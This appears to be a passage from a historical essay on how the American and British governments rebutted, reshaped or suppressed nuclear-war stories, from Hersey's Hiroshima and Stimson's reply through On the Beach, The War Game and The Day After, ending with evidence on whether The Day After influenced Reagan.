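*Dr. Strangelove* is the more famous film today. Lindley, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, says in his teaching guide *What I Learned Since I Stopped Worrying and Studied the Movie* that he shows the film there every year. He quotes the defence analyst John Pike's remark that you can learn everything there is to know about nuclear strategy from it, and calls this only a mild overstatement. But *Fail-Safe* has not been forgotten, and the American network CBS staged it as a live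 television play in 2000.

*Dr. Strangelove* did well at the box office, while *Fail-Safe* did badly despite good reviews. The reason may be the order of release rather than tone. Kubrick and George had sued over the similarities between *Fail-Safe* and *Red Alert*, and after the settlement Columbia released both films, with Kubrick's first. By the time *Fail-Safe* came out in October, audiences had already seen the story as a comedy.

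Claims that satire suits the subject better rest on critics' opinions. The India Forum (2025) finds the genre "quite effective" at conveying the enormities of nuclear planning, while some reviewers in 1964 found *Dr. Strangelove* juvenile and offensive. One good argument for the claim, however, is that a satire of reasoning is harder to refute with technical detail and doesn't go out of date when the equipment changes. Time magazine could rebut *Fail-Safe* by explaining how go orders worked, and anyone who believed the explanation had a reason to dismiss the story. Facts about radios or codes don't rebut the joke in *Dr. Strangelove* that a secret deterrent deters nobody.

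The usual reply is that laughter releases the worry that might have made people act. *Truth stranger than 'Strangelove'*, a 2004 New York Times article, gives this some support. It notes that official secrecy left audiences almost no way to tell how accurate the film was, so it was easy to laugh off. But a comedy might also attract people who would avoid a serious film about nuclear war. Nobody seems to have asked viewers of either film in 1964 what they believed or planned to do, as researchers later did with *The Day After*. More than fifty years later, Ellsberg said he was "dumbstruck" by the scene about the stop order, but he already knew the war plans, so he was not a typical viewer.

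## Hersey's Hiroshima and the official account of the bombing

John Hersey's report *Hiroshima* filled *The New Yorker* of 31 August 1946. Defenders of the atomic bombings replied the following February with an article in *Harper's Magazine*, signed by Henry Stimson, who had been Secretary of War when the bombs were dropped. Their reply was much more effective than the Air Force's film rebutting stories of accidental war seventeen years later, which the Air Force seems never to have shown anyone.

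### Six people

American readers already knew that one bomb had destroyed the city. Rothman (1997), in *The Publication of "Hiroshima" in The New Yorker*, cites a *Collier's* story from the spring of 1946 that gave the pressure of the blast in pounds per square foot and described burns that followed the stripes of men's shirts. Most such stories gave readers nobody to identify with, only the number of dead followed by a plea for civil defence or international control.

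Hersey, a war reporter and novelist, spent three weeks in Japan that May and chose six of the survivors he interviewed: a clerk, a tailor's widow with three small children, two doctors, a Methodist pastor and a German priest. He follows them from when they woke up, through the flash and the fires, to their lives several months later. By then some have had radiation sickness, and the widow's hair has fallen out. This was largely new to Americans. Greg Mitchell, who has written several books on the subject, says in Mother Jones' *A Magazine Story Opened Eyes to Hiroshima's Horror* (2020) that the government had withheld almost all photographs, film and first-person accounts of what the bombs did to people.

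Hersey wrote in a flat style and gave no opinion on whether the United States should have dropped the bomb. He later told the historian Paul Boyer that a show of passion would have put him between the reader and the survivors.

Hersey chose his six survivors because they were good interview subjects, not because they represented the city, where about 100,000 people died. The critic Mary McCarthy complained that to do the bomb justice he "would have had to interview the dead". His account follows survivors, as do the novels about small towns that survive a nuclear war, but Hersey's survivors spend much of the report among people who are burned, trapped or dying.

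The magazine had a circulation of about 300,000, and the issue sold out at once. People resold 15-cent copies for $15 or $20, and Albert Einstein tried to order a thousand. From 9 September, actors read the whole text on ABC radio over four evenings. The BBC and the national networks in Canada and Australia also broadcast it. The Book-of-the-Month Club sent every member a free copy of the book. It has sold more than three million copies.

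The BBC's *How John Hersey's Hiroshima revealed the horror of the bomb* reports that nearly all the readers' letters were admiring. *Reactions to John Hersey's Hiroshima Shook the Pro-Bomb Narrative* (2023) describes a student who admitted never having pictured the victims as separate people before. A scientist who had helped build the bomb told a friend that he wept as he read, remembering the champagne dinner he and his colleagues had held on the day of the bombing. Another reader called the report marvelous and wanted to "drop a handful on Moscow".

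The letters are good evidence that their writers felt strongly, but readers who were unmoved had little reason to write. Admiring the report also did not commit anyone to condemning the bombing. A *New York Times* editorial told every American who had joked about atom bombs to read Hersey, but it also made clear that the paper did not regret their use.

### Conant's letter

James Conant, the president of Harvard, helped direct the wartime bomb programme and sat on the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman to use the bomb on Japan. He was worrying about public opinion months before Hersey's report appeared. In the newsletter of the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations (2002), his biographer James Hershberg describes a letter that Conant sent in March 1946 to the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. Niebuhr had signed a draft church statement calling the bombing "morally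 indefensible". Conant replied that disavowing the bomb's use on Japan meant giving up such weapons for the future, and Niebuhr then worked to soften the statement.

The criticism grew that summer. In July the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study, concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, without the bombs or an invasion. In September Admiral William Halsey called the bomb "an unnecessary experiment". Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, praised Hersey and asked why the country's leaders had ignored scientists who wanted to demonstrate the bomb before using it on people.

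On 23 September Conant wrote to Harvey Bundy, a former assistant to Stimson, that "this type of comment" disturbed him. He wanted someone with Stimson's authority to publish a "statement of fact". Stimson agreed, and Bundy's son McGeorge drafted the article. He worked from rough drafts by his father, by General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb programme, and by two others.

Conant then edited the draft and wrote a passage himself. According to The New York Review of Books, which credits Hershberg with uncovering Conant's role, he also wanted to cut a discussion of letting Japan keep its emperor because it "diverts one's mind from the general line of argumentation". Stimson told a friend he had rarely had so much doubt about a paper, but in print he called the article an exact description of what he and his colleagues had thought and done, based on the records and his own clear memory.

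Hersey's report was one cause of Stimson's article. Conant's concern about the report is documented, but he had been making the same case since March, and Truman had separately urged Stimson to set out the facts. The article also reads more like a reply to Cousins's questions than to Hersey's report, which had not discussed whether a demonstration would have worked. Stimson would probably have written something anyway, but Hersey gave the critics a much larger audience and made a reply more urgent.

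### A different question

Stimson's article is a counter-narrative, a rival account meant to replace the meaning a story has given to an event. This differs from censorship, which keeps a story from its audience, and from factual correction, which disputes particular statements in it. The Authors League of America accused the occupation authorities in Japan of censorship for holding up a Japanese edition of Hersey's book, a charge General Douglas MacArthur denied. *Time* magazine tried to correct *Fail-Safe* by explaining how bombers received their orders.

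Stimson (1947) explained the government's reasons for the bombing in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. He did not mention Hersey or challenge anything in his account of what had happened to people. Stimson wrote that the bombing had killed more than a hundred thousand Japanese and that he did not wish to "gloss over it". He called the bombing "our least abhorrent choice".

Readers could therefore accept both Hersey's account and the official one. Someone could believe every detail about the widow and her children and also believe that an invasion would have left many more widows. Similarly, Fiske's review of four decades of surveys found that the typical American thought the use of the bomb in 1945 was necessary and proper but did not accept any further use. Stimson encouraged this view by writing that the bombs had shown "that we must never have another war".

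The two accounts conflict for a reader who finishes Hersey's *Hiroshima* ashamed of what the United States did. Stimson offered that reader relief by arguing that no responsible person in his position could have done otherwise. His argument depends on whether he was right about the alternatives to using the bomb.

### How the article's claims have held up

Stimson's best-known claim is that invading Japan might have caused "over a million casualties, to American forces alone". He wrote that he "was informed" of the number but did not say by whom. Casualties include the wounded and missing as well as the dead, so if one in four had died, the figure would mean about 250,000 deaths. Many people, including Mitchell, have since repeated the figure as a million lives saved. *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory* gives Stimson's figure as half a million casualties and calls even that vastly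 inflated.

Not all defenders of the bombing rely on the estimate. Newman (2003), in *Moral Judgments and Wars of the Twentieth Century*, considers the dispute over numbers irrelevant. He objects that both sides count Japanese civilians and Allied soldiers but forget the 20 million people, mostly other Asians, who he says died as victims of Japan's empire. More were dying every day the war continued. This is a strong argument for ending the war quickly, but it favours the bomb only if the alternatives would have taken longer.

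Stimson presented those other ways as hopeless. *Four Days in May*, a study of his part in the decision, notes that defenders of the bombing insisted only after the war that they had faced a stark choice between invasion and the bomb. Stimson's own article contains evidence against this claim. It reprints his memorandum to Truman of 2 July 1945, in which he called Japan "susceptible to reason" and advised that an offer to keep the dynasty "would substantially add to the chances of acceptance". The Allies' ultimatum later that month left the offer out. Conant had not managed to remove the subject completely, so a careful reader in 1947 could have found an option that the government had not tried.

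Stimson also wrote that the bomb was the controlling factor in Japan's surrender. He cited a report by the Strategic Bombing Survey in support, although the Survey had concluded that the bombs were unnecessary. That conclusion is itself doubtful. Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?*, which is critical of the bombing, calls it unlikely because Tokyo was refusing to yield. Stimson did not mention that the Soviet Union had entered the war against Japan on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima. Bunk sees the Soviet attack as decisive, while Newman, who defends the bombing, credits it together with the two bombs.

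Stimson's article makes the decision look more deliberate than it was. Stimson wrote that the Interim Committee "carefully considered" a warning and a demonstration, but Hershberg knows of only one discussion of whether to use the bomb at all, an informal conversation over lunch. Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". The historian Alex Wellerstein told Will Thomas in an interview that this entry helped convince him that nobody had briefed the president in detail.

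Conant gave a second reason for using the bomb, which the article omits. He told a clergyman in December 1945 that the public would not accept strict control of atomic weapons unless someone first demonstrated one in combat. He gave Harvey Bundy the same reason in the letter that led to the article. Hershberg is unsure whether Conant believed this during the war or was justifying himself afterwards.

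Some critics suspect that the government's real aim was to intimidate the Soviet Union. Barton Bernstein, a historian whose work on Stimson's article includes *Seizing the contested terrain of early nuclear history* (1993), regards the effect on the Soviets as a "bonus" rather than the main reason for the bombing. Stimson's claim that the government mainly wanted to end the war has therefore held up better than his account of the options it had.

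### The Beginning or the End

Officials had more direct control over Hollywood's first drama about the bomb, MGM's *The Beginning or the End*, which opened the same month Stimson's article appeared. A chemist at the Oak Ridge bomb plant feared an arms race and suggested the film to the actress Donna Reed, his former pupil, as a warning. According to The Appendix's *Box Office Bomb* (2012), early drafts of the script included burned bodies in the ruins of Hiroshima.

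MGM then paid Groves $10,000 as a consultant and let him approve the script. *From Hiroshima to Hollywood* (Mitchell, 2020) describes how the script lost Nagasaki and the scenes of victims, and gained an attack by anti-aircraft fire and Japanese fighters on the *Enola Gay*, the plane that bombed Hiroshima. No such attack happened. In one draft, a German scientist brings uranium to Japan by submarine and learns that his new laboratory is in Hiroshima. Even Groves objected to that scene, and the studio cut it.

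The White House also intervened. After a screening in Washington in October 1946, the columnist Walter Lippmann objected that the film had Truman deciding to use the bomb with hardly any thought. Truman's press secretary, Charles Ross, demanded a new version of the scene. Mother Jones' *How the President Rewrote Hollywood's First Nuke Epic* compares the script MGM sent him with the one he returned:

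- The bomb would now shorten the war by "at least a year", where MGM had written "approximately a year".
- The suggestion by some scientists to drop it first on an uninhabited area was gone.
- When Ross's character says that the president must have had sleepless nights, Truman no longer answers, "Yes, it has cost me some sleep."

MGM filmed the scene exactly as the White House had revised it, with a different actor as Truman.

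This was much closer to censorship than Stimson's article was, since audiences never saw the original story, although the studio had agreed to the arrangement. It also produced a plainer falsehood. In the film, Truman says that the Army will shower the target cities with leaflets for ten days, "telling them what is coming". In *Harper's* that same month, Stimson reported that the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb without warning of the nature of the weapon. A moviegoer who believed the scene would have been misled about what the people of Hiroshima knew. Few people may have seen it, since the film lost money and reviews were lukewarm or worse.

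### What changed

The clearest documented effect of Stimson's article was on the press. *Harper's* let newspapers reprint it without charge, and the *Washington Post* and many others did so in full. *The New York Times*, which had praised Hersey and occasionally questioned the bombing in its editorials, now called Stimson's reasoning "irrefutable". The shift was modest, since the paper had not regretted the bombing in August. A decade later, a U.S. Army (1957) history still called the article the first authoritative explanation of the decision.

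An effect on policy is harder to find. Conant told Stimson that the Russians would accept American proposals on atomic energy only if they believed that the United States would use the bomb again, and that unchecked criticism would have weakened this threat. The Soviet Union did not accept the proposals. Mitchell notes that the new Atomic Energy Commission agreed to put weapons first soon after Stimson's article appeared, but the minutes he quotes do not link that choice to Stimson. Hersey's report did not lead to a mass movement or a law either, and Rothman doubts that it affected military strategy.

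Polls on the bombing itself leave a long gap at the important time. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) gives these results:

| Year | Pollster and method | Approved, or called it justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Gallup, face to face | 85% |
| 1990 | Gallup, by phone | 53% |
| 1991–2005 | Gallup, four phone polls | 53% to 59% |
| 2015 | Pew, by phone | 56% |
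| 2025 | Pew, online or by phone | 35% |

Approval of the bombing fell by 32 points between the first poll, taken a year before Hersey's report, and the second, taken 43 years after Stimson's article. Two polls so far apart cannot show whether any of the fall came in the autumn of 1946, or whether Stimson reversed it. Hersey's report may have contributed to the long decline, but so may the Vietnam War, the arms race and the deaths of most of the people who had been adults in 1945.

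The drop since 2015 in the share of Americans who call the bombing justified is smaller than it looks, because Pew first offered "not sure" as an answer in 2025. That year 33% chose it, while 31% said the bombing was not justified. Among people who took a side, the share calling it justified fell from about 62% in 2015 to 53% in 2025. Older Americans are still more likely to call it justified, with 48% of those aged 65 and over saying so in 2025, compared with 27% of those under 30. Among the younger group, 44% said it was not justified.

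## Governments that rebutted or suppressed nuclear war stories

In his *Harper's* article, Stimson accepted Hersey's facts and argued about what they meant. Officials responded to later nuclear stories in four main ways. They withheld a story from its audience, disputed its facts, dismissed it as too slight to worry about, or agreed with its message and presented it as an argument for existing policy. The American government used the last three together in response to the film of *On the Beach* in 1959.

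### The fallout in On the Beach

In Nevil Shute's novel, the warring countries have put cobalt in their hydrogen bombs. Neutrons turn the cobalt into cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating radiation and takes more than five years to lose half its strength. In the novel, winds slowly carry it south until nobody is left. Shute was an engineer, and his handwritten calculations about cobalt survive with the manuscript, according to Broderick's study *Fallout On the Beach*. The idea was already familiar. In 1953, when Australians feared that Britain might test a cobalt bomb in their country, a Melbourne newspaper quoted Albert Einstein and two local physicists on the bomb's power to end life on earth.

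One of the plot's two physical problems is that ordinary fallout weakens too fast to be deadly after a long journey. Cobalt solves this because cobalt-60 keeps about 96% of its radioactivity after 100 days, whereas ordinary fallout has about a ten-thousandth of what it had at one hour.

The other problem is that fallout comes down, the heavier particles within a day or so. Rain removes most of the fine dust in the lower air within weeks, before much of it can cross the equator. Only material that reaches the stratosphere stays up long enough to spread over the globe, and it spreads thinly. Killing everyone would therefore take an enormous number of cobalt weapons built for the purpose, and the dust would still settle unevenly. Without cobalt, the fallout in the plot would be far too weak to kill everyone, according to the National Academy of Sciences figures that Schell quoted.

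The film made the error worse by giving less detail about the cause. In the scenes Broderick quotes, a scientist played by Fred Astaire blames faulty vacuum tubes, a frightened man at a radar screen and countries that all had "an atomic bomb", but he never mentions cobalt. Viewers who had not read the novel could easily have concluded that the weapons of 1959 would poison Australia.

### The government's guide to the film

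The director, Stanley Kramer, wanted a nuclear submarine for the film, but the Navy's information office objected that helping him would "dignify the story". The head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, thought the government would have more influence if it cooperated. By the time he overruled his staff, Kramer had finished the main filming with the Australian Navy's help, using a conventional submarine made up to look like a nuclear one. Kramer could do without the U.S. Navy's help, whereas MGM had wanted General Groves's approval for *The Beginning or the End*, which allowed him to reshape that film.

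Kramer arranged for the film to open on 17 December 1959 in the United States and fifteen foreign cities. On 4 December the United States Information Agency, which ran American propaganda abroad, sent its overseas posts a guide to answering questions about the film. A week later the Cabinet, chaired by Vice President Nixon, discussed it. The agency's director said that the government had no business criticising or suppressing the film, but that officials should not endorse its errors. Leo Hoegh, who ran civil defence, called it very harmful because it created "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and discouraged people from preparing.

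The guide's first instruction was for diplomats to play down the film politely, with "matter-of-fact interest, showing no special concern". *Responding to the release of “On the Beach”* (Langbart, 2021) describes the State Department's copy, on which somebody underlined "matter-of-fact interest" and drew a row of faces above it, including happy, sad and blank ones. In private, officials were quite concerned. An aide to the Secretary of State wrote in November that the White House wanted help to "scotch" foreign ambassadors' support for a charity screening in Washington, and the agency asked its posts to report all public reaction by wire.

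The agency then called the film scientifically inaccurate and wrote that fallout would affect only the countries attacked and those close by. In the Southern Hemisphere, it said, "if any protection at all were needed, an ordinary basement would suffice". Common Dreams quotes this line as typical of official reassurance.

The claim about basements is true for a house in Melbourne in an ordinary nuclear war, but mainly because the family would not need a basement. The dose the Academy estimated for the Southern Hemisphere is less than people receive from natural radiation over the same decades. Some of that dose would also come through food, and a basement can't prevent that.

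Nearer the explosions, a basement could save lives. Suppose it cuts the radiation from outside to a tenth, and that fallout outside gives 100 rems an hour one hour after the explosion. Ordinary fallout fades quickly, so a person who stayed outdoors would receive about 500 rems in all, which is probably fatal, and a person in the basement about 50, which is not. Cobalt-60 that gave only 1 rem an hour would hardly fade, so the person outdoors would receive 500 rems in three weeks and the person in the basement would receive the same dose in about seven months. The body copes better with a slow dose, but people would have to leave the basement for food, and five years later the ground would still be about half as radioactive. A basement would mostly just delay exposure to the fallout from the weapon in Shute's novel.

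The agency was therefore right about the war that the two superpowers could have fought in 1959, but it did not answer the story Shute had written. Broderick calls this a straw man, which is fair as a defence of the novel but less so of the film. He also argues that secret war plans contradicted the guide by predicting heavy casualties from fallout in neighbouring countries, but the guide had allowed for countries close by. The claim that "no one in the southern hemisphere would be killed, or probably even made sick" is easier to challenge, because later research on smoke and famine makes it doubtful, for reasons nobody knew in 1959.

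The Atomic Energy Commission's answers about the film were more misleading. Langbart (2025), in *More on preparing for the release of “On the Beach”*, dates the guidance that sent them to overseas posts to 30 December, nearly two weeks after the premieres. The Commission cited a congressional study of a war of about 3,900 megatons, in which 30% of Americans would die, and said that preparation could cut this to 3%. But the same study attributed three quarters of the deaths to blast, burns and immediate radiation. Perfect protection from fallout would have prevented only the other quarter, leaving the toll at 22% or 23%. Reaching 3% would have required shelters that withstood blast and heat, which the country did not have. The war in the study was also fairly small. The physicist Ralph Lapp, who had worked for the Commission, calculated that 10,000 megatons would kill 80% of Americans without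 shelter within two months.

The agency also hoped to adopt part of the film's message. It feared that viewers would want "radical solutions" such as banning the bomb, and told diplomats to steer them towards "safeguarded disarmament", meaning cuts that each side could verify and that covered conventional weapons too. Posts were to argue that war itself was the evil, "not any particular weapon". That argument fits the film poorly, because its victims live thousands of miles from any fighting.

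No evidence shows that the guide reduced the audience. *International Reaction to the Motion Picture "On the Beach"* (Langbart 2022) collects diplomats' reports on the premieres. Six of nine critics in West Berlin disliked the film, while reviews in Toronto were excellent. A Dutch newspaper wrote that the filmmakers could have avoided much misinformation by calling it science fiction. That was close to the agency's own line, but the consulate did not claim to have suggested it. The consulate in Toronto reported that local critics put "little emphasis on social and political significance". Common Dreams quotes this remark as though it came from a second official guide, but it describes reviews and doesn't show the government playing the film down.

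### Who kept The War Game off television?

The British government had influenced what the BBC could say about nuclear weapons since at least 1955, when Winston Churchill's ministers threatened to veto programmes that described the weapons' effects too vividly. The BBC then dropped a radio programme on the hydrogen bomb and a television appearance by the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary, handled the matter for Churchill and led Britain's secret planning for nuclear war from 1947 to 1962. By 1965 he was Lord Normanbrook, chairman of the BBC's governors, and Peter Watkins had made a film to show the public much of what Brook had told four prime ministers in private.

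*The War Game* shows an attack on Kent in the style of a news documentary, with firestorms, radiation sickness and the collapse of civil defence and public order. Normanbrook and the BBC's director-general, Sir Hugh Greene, had wanted to shelve it at the script stage. Huw Wheldon, the head of documentaries, persuaded them to let Watkins make it, on condition that they would decide whether to broadcast it after seeing it. *Who banned The War Game?* (Cook, 2017) uses Cabinet Office files to reconstruct what happened next.

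| Date in 1965 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–7 September | Normanbrook tells his successor as Cabinet Secretary, Sir Burke Trend, that the government should see the film before the BBC decides |
| 8 September | At lunch with a minister, Herbert Bowden, Greene offers to announce any ban as the BBC's own decision |
| 24 September | Trend and officials from the Home Office, Ministry of Defence and Post Office watch the film at the BBC |
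| 27 September | Trend drafts possible grounds for objecting to it |
| 12 October | The prime minister, Harold Wilson, decides that the government will offer no view |
| 5 November | Trend gives Normanbrook the officials' criticisms |
| 26 November | The BBC announces that it will not broadcast the film |

In his draft, Trend asked his colleagues whether they agreed that this was not a "horror" film by the standards of other violent films on television. If they did, he thought they could object only that the film was inaccurate and misleading, or that showing it would be politically inexpedient. He told Bowden on 6 October that the difficulty was "to think of some reason for suppressing the film" that would not look political. The BBC then gave the reason Trend had set aside, announcing that the film was "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting".

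Wilson did not ask for a ban. His office suggested that the BBC could follow the film with a discussion if "the right people" took part. At the November meeting Trend repeated that ministers had no view, then said officials disliked that the film left out the diplomacy that would come before a war and showed civil defence in disarray. Normanbrook said that he personally thought the BBC should not show it. Afterwards he wrote to Greene that "Whitehall will be relieved if the BBC decides not to show it". The BBC's archive contains no record of the decision.

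Historians disagree about who was responsible for the ban. Cook attributes it to many people, in Whitehall as well as the BBC, and sees it as an example of an institution censoring itself so that ministers don't have to. Chapman, in *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)* (2006), argues that Normanbrook was responsible, with Greene's support. He attributes the decision to the BBC's institutions and culture, and rejects Watkins's claim of a conspiracy to hide the truth about nuclear war. Greene always said that the decision was his alone.

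Chapman has the better case on who decided against broadcasting the film. Normanbrook and Greene doubted it before any official had seen it. At the September lunch, more than two weeks before the screening, they were already assuming the answer would be no. The government had also offered them a way to broadcast it, which they did not take.

But the files support Cook's claim that the BBC did not act independently. Its two leaders asked for the government's opinion and offered to conceal its part in the decision, while Bowden chaired a committee considering whether to put advertising on BBC radio. The BBC's statement that it had acted without "outside pressure of any kind" was at best half true. Normanbrook and Greene would probably have withheld the film without hearing from Whitehall, but they might have found it harder to overrule Wheldon and his colleagues. The BBC's stated reason may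 even have been partly sincere, since Greene later said that the film had horrified him more than it had Normanbrook.

The film was more accurate about the effects of an attack than its official critics. Trend's draft identified no factual error in its account of them, and the historian Matthew Grant, whom Cook quotes, thinks the reality would have been worse. According to *The War Game, a case study* (2026), a top secret Cabinet Office report had concluded in 1954 that plans for civil defence were completely inadequate. Wilson's government was reviewing civil defence during the dispute over the film and cut it heavily in 1966. Cook suggests that a broadcast might have led the public to demand more spending on shelters and rescue services just as ministers were preparing to cut it. The complaint about the missing diplomacy is more reasonable, because viewers could have concluded that war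 was more likely than it was, though any film about a nuclear attack has to assume that diplomacy has failed.

The ban made the film famous, but fewer people saw it than would have seen a broadcast. The National Film Theatre in London showed it in 1966, according to BFI's *How the nuclear attack locations from Peter Watkins’ The War Game*, and it won an Oscar for best documentary. Antinuclear groups hired it for public halls and schools for years, and Shaw (2006), in *The BBC, the State and Cold War Culture*, calls it a highly effective recruiting tool for them. When the BBC broadcast it in 1985, the presenter Ludovic Kennedy estimated that up to 6 million people had already seen it, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*.

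A single broadcast in 1965 might have reached as many people in an evening, and its audience would have included viewers who were simply watching whatever was on. Those who went to a screening by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament usually already thought the subject mattered. The ban therefore probably helped the campaign strengthen the commitment of people already close to it, but kept the film from most of those it might have surprised.

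### The White House and The Day After

The Pentagon had as little success with ABC as the Navy had with Kramer. According to Overpeck, it insisted that the script of *The Day After* blame the Soviet Union for the war, and the filmmakers gave up its help rather than agree. Supporters of deterrence had found a reference to the new American missiles in Western Europe inflammatory, and the filmmakers did remove it. Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon refused to let them use its footage of nuclear explosions.

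By the time of the broadcast, the White House had a three-part plan for dealing with the film, which Underwood (2011) describes in *The Apocalypse will be Televised* using records in the Reagan Library. Officials would restate the case for deterrence and send senior figures such as George Shultz and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, on television to reassure people. They were also prepared to accuse opponents of sympathy with Communism.

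David Gergen complained that *The Day After* would leave people hopeless. Hoegh had said the same of *On the Beach*, and in 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had objected to "scaring the daylights out of everyone". They had a point, since people felt less able to influence events after watching *The Day After*. But each official also needed people to believe in his own remedy, which was shelters for Hoegh and the president's policies for Gergen.

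Shultz's appearance on ABC, minutes after the film ended, is the clearest case of a government adopting a story's message. He disputed nothing that viewers had just seen, and said that American policy had long existed to prevent it. He would have lost an argument over the film's accuracy, because its picture of a ruined Kansas was much closer to the truth than Thomas K. Jones's promise that everyone with a shovel would survive. Shultz's position required him to leave such promises out.

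Shultz's own claim about deterrence is harder to check, because neither a film in which deterrence fails once nor anything he said that evening could settle whether it makes war less likely over forty years. He was right that American governments had long said they wanted to prevent nuclear war. It was less true that this had been the Reagan administration's only message, since some of its officials had spent two years talking about how to survive one.

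Shultz may have contributed to the rise in support for Reagan that Adams's team measured that night, but support for the freeze did not fall, as it might have if he had persuaded viewers about weapons. A better test would compare people who turned off the television when the film ended with those who stayed to hear him, although those who stayed were probably already more interested in politics. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

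The official response did nothing to shrink the audience, and by adding to the argument beforehand it probably helped to enlarge it.

### A House of Dynamite

Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* reached Netflix in October 2025. In it, a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, and the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California fail to destroy it in flight. The fictional defense secretary complains that $50 billion has bought a 50% chance of stopping it.

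On 16 October the Missile Defense Agency, which is responsible for the real interceptors, circulated an internal memo about the film so that its leaders would not be "surprised" by the topic (The Japan Times, 2025). The agency belittled the film by noting that it was meant for "the entertainment of the audience" (The Washington Times, 2025). It also corrected the film's figure, writing that its interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade" (TheWrap, *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’*).

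Common Dreams contrasts this with the 55% success rate that the Center for Arms Control gives for the system's controlled tests. Both figures can be correct, because one covers recent tests and the other includes the earlier failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* points out that there have been only three tests in the last decade. Interceptors with a 55% chance of hitting their targets would succeed three times in a row about one time in six, and at the film's 50% they would do so one time in eight. Three successes are therefore weak evidence that the interceptors are much better than the film suggests.

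The 55% includes failures of older equipment, so today's rate could be well above it if the agency has fixed the faults. The military would also fire more than one interceptor. If each had a 55% chance of hitting and they failed independently, two would both miss about one time in five, and four would all miss about one time in 24. A design fault common to all of them would make a complete failure more likely. In conditions like those of the tests, the defense secretary's 50% is probably too low for a whole volley, but the miss in the film is entirely possible.

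A real attack would probably not resemble the tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the agency has tested the system only against the simplest and least likely kind of threat, and that nobody knows how well it would work in a realistic attack. It also considers the attack in the film artificially easy. A writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point objected instead that no enemy would launch just one missile. This makes the plot less likely but does little to defend the interceptors. The CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* quotes the programme's aim as defence against a "limited ballistic missile attack", which would include a single missile.

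The agency had written the memo only for its own leaders, but Bloomberg obtained it and reported on it on 25 October, just after the film's release on Netflix. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts then published a letter arguing that the film's account of the test record matched the public one. The memo gave the film more publicity, but no viewing figures show whether it also brought in more viewers.

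## Did The Day After change Reagan's policy?

The White House treated *The Day After* mainly as a publicity problem, but the film's admirers claim that it changed President Reagan's mind. Reagan "was swayed", according to KMUW's *How a movie shot 40 years ago in Kansas changed the trajectory* (2023). Spinazze (2018), in *Immerse yourself in a movie that changed the world*, reports that Reagan wrote that the film had changed his mind about nuclear policy.

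The claim that the film changed Reagan's policy has four steps. Reagan saw the film, it depressed him, his policy towards the Soviet Union then softened, and the softer policy led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which the superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The evidence for the first two steps is excellent. But the treaty came more than four years after them, and in that time the United States held a presidential election and the Soviet Union changed leaders twice.

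### The diary

Reagan himself asked for a copy of *The Day After*. The media scholar David Craig, who wrote a book on the film, says in a 2023 article for Military History Now that Reagan did so over his chief of staff's objections and that ABC's legal department sent the copy. Reagan watched it at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast.

In his diary entry for that day, which the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation publishes online, Reagan called the film "powerfully done" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had not sold any of its 25 advertising spots and said he could see why. He couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He concluded that the country must do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war.

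Few claims about nuclear films rest on evidence as good as Reagan's private diary entry, written the day he saw *The Day After*. But the lesson he drew from the film supported the policy he already had. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* slightly overstates this, since people who feel vindicated are not usually depressed. He seems to have found the film upsetting but seen no reason to change course.

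Reagan mentioned the film again in his diary entry for 18 November, two days before the broadcast. He called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why "we must keep on doing what we're doing". The same day, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on the complete American plan in the event of a nuclear attack, which he found "a most sobering experience". The Chiefs had been preparing the briefing for two years, after Reagan requested it in October 1981, so the film didn't prompt it.

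Craig quotes Reagan as adding that the events in the briefing paralleled those in the ABC movie. Those words are not in the Foundation's text of the diary, but they match a passage in Reagan's autobiography, *An American Life*, published in 1990, after he had signed the treaty and left office. According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*, the autobiography credits the film with putting Reagan on the path to cooperation with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The closest passage seems to be the one about the briefing, which only compares the briefing's picture of nuclear war with the film's. It does suggest that the film helped him imagine what the generals were describing.

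There is also no good evidence that Reagan watched the broadcast. GBH's *Forty years after 'The Day After'* (2023) counts him among the 100 million people who tuned in, but his *Diary Entry* for 20 November says that he watched *Robin Hood* and doesn't mention *The Day After*. Gizmodo takes this to mean that he watched *Robin Hood* instead, but he watched it in the afternoon, so he could still have seen the broadcast that evening.

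Two days after the broadcast, Reagan said publicly that the film had in effect told people what they already knew. The remark is weak evidence of his private opinion, because his staff had been planning the administration's response for weeks. Maar describes a memo in which David Gergen advised Reagan to present the question as how to prevent a nuclear holocaust, and to present support for his policies as the only correct answer.

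### The telegram and the biographer

The most quoted evidence that the film influenced the treaty is a telegram. Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) reports that Reagan sent it to the director, Nicholas Meyer, after the signing, and that it read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." Such a telegram would be almost ideal evidence for the attribution test, because the decision-maker himself would be linking the film to the decision.

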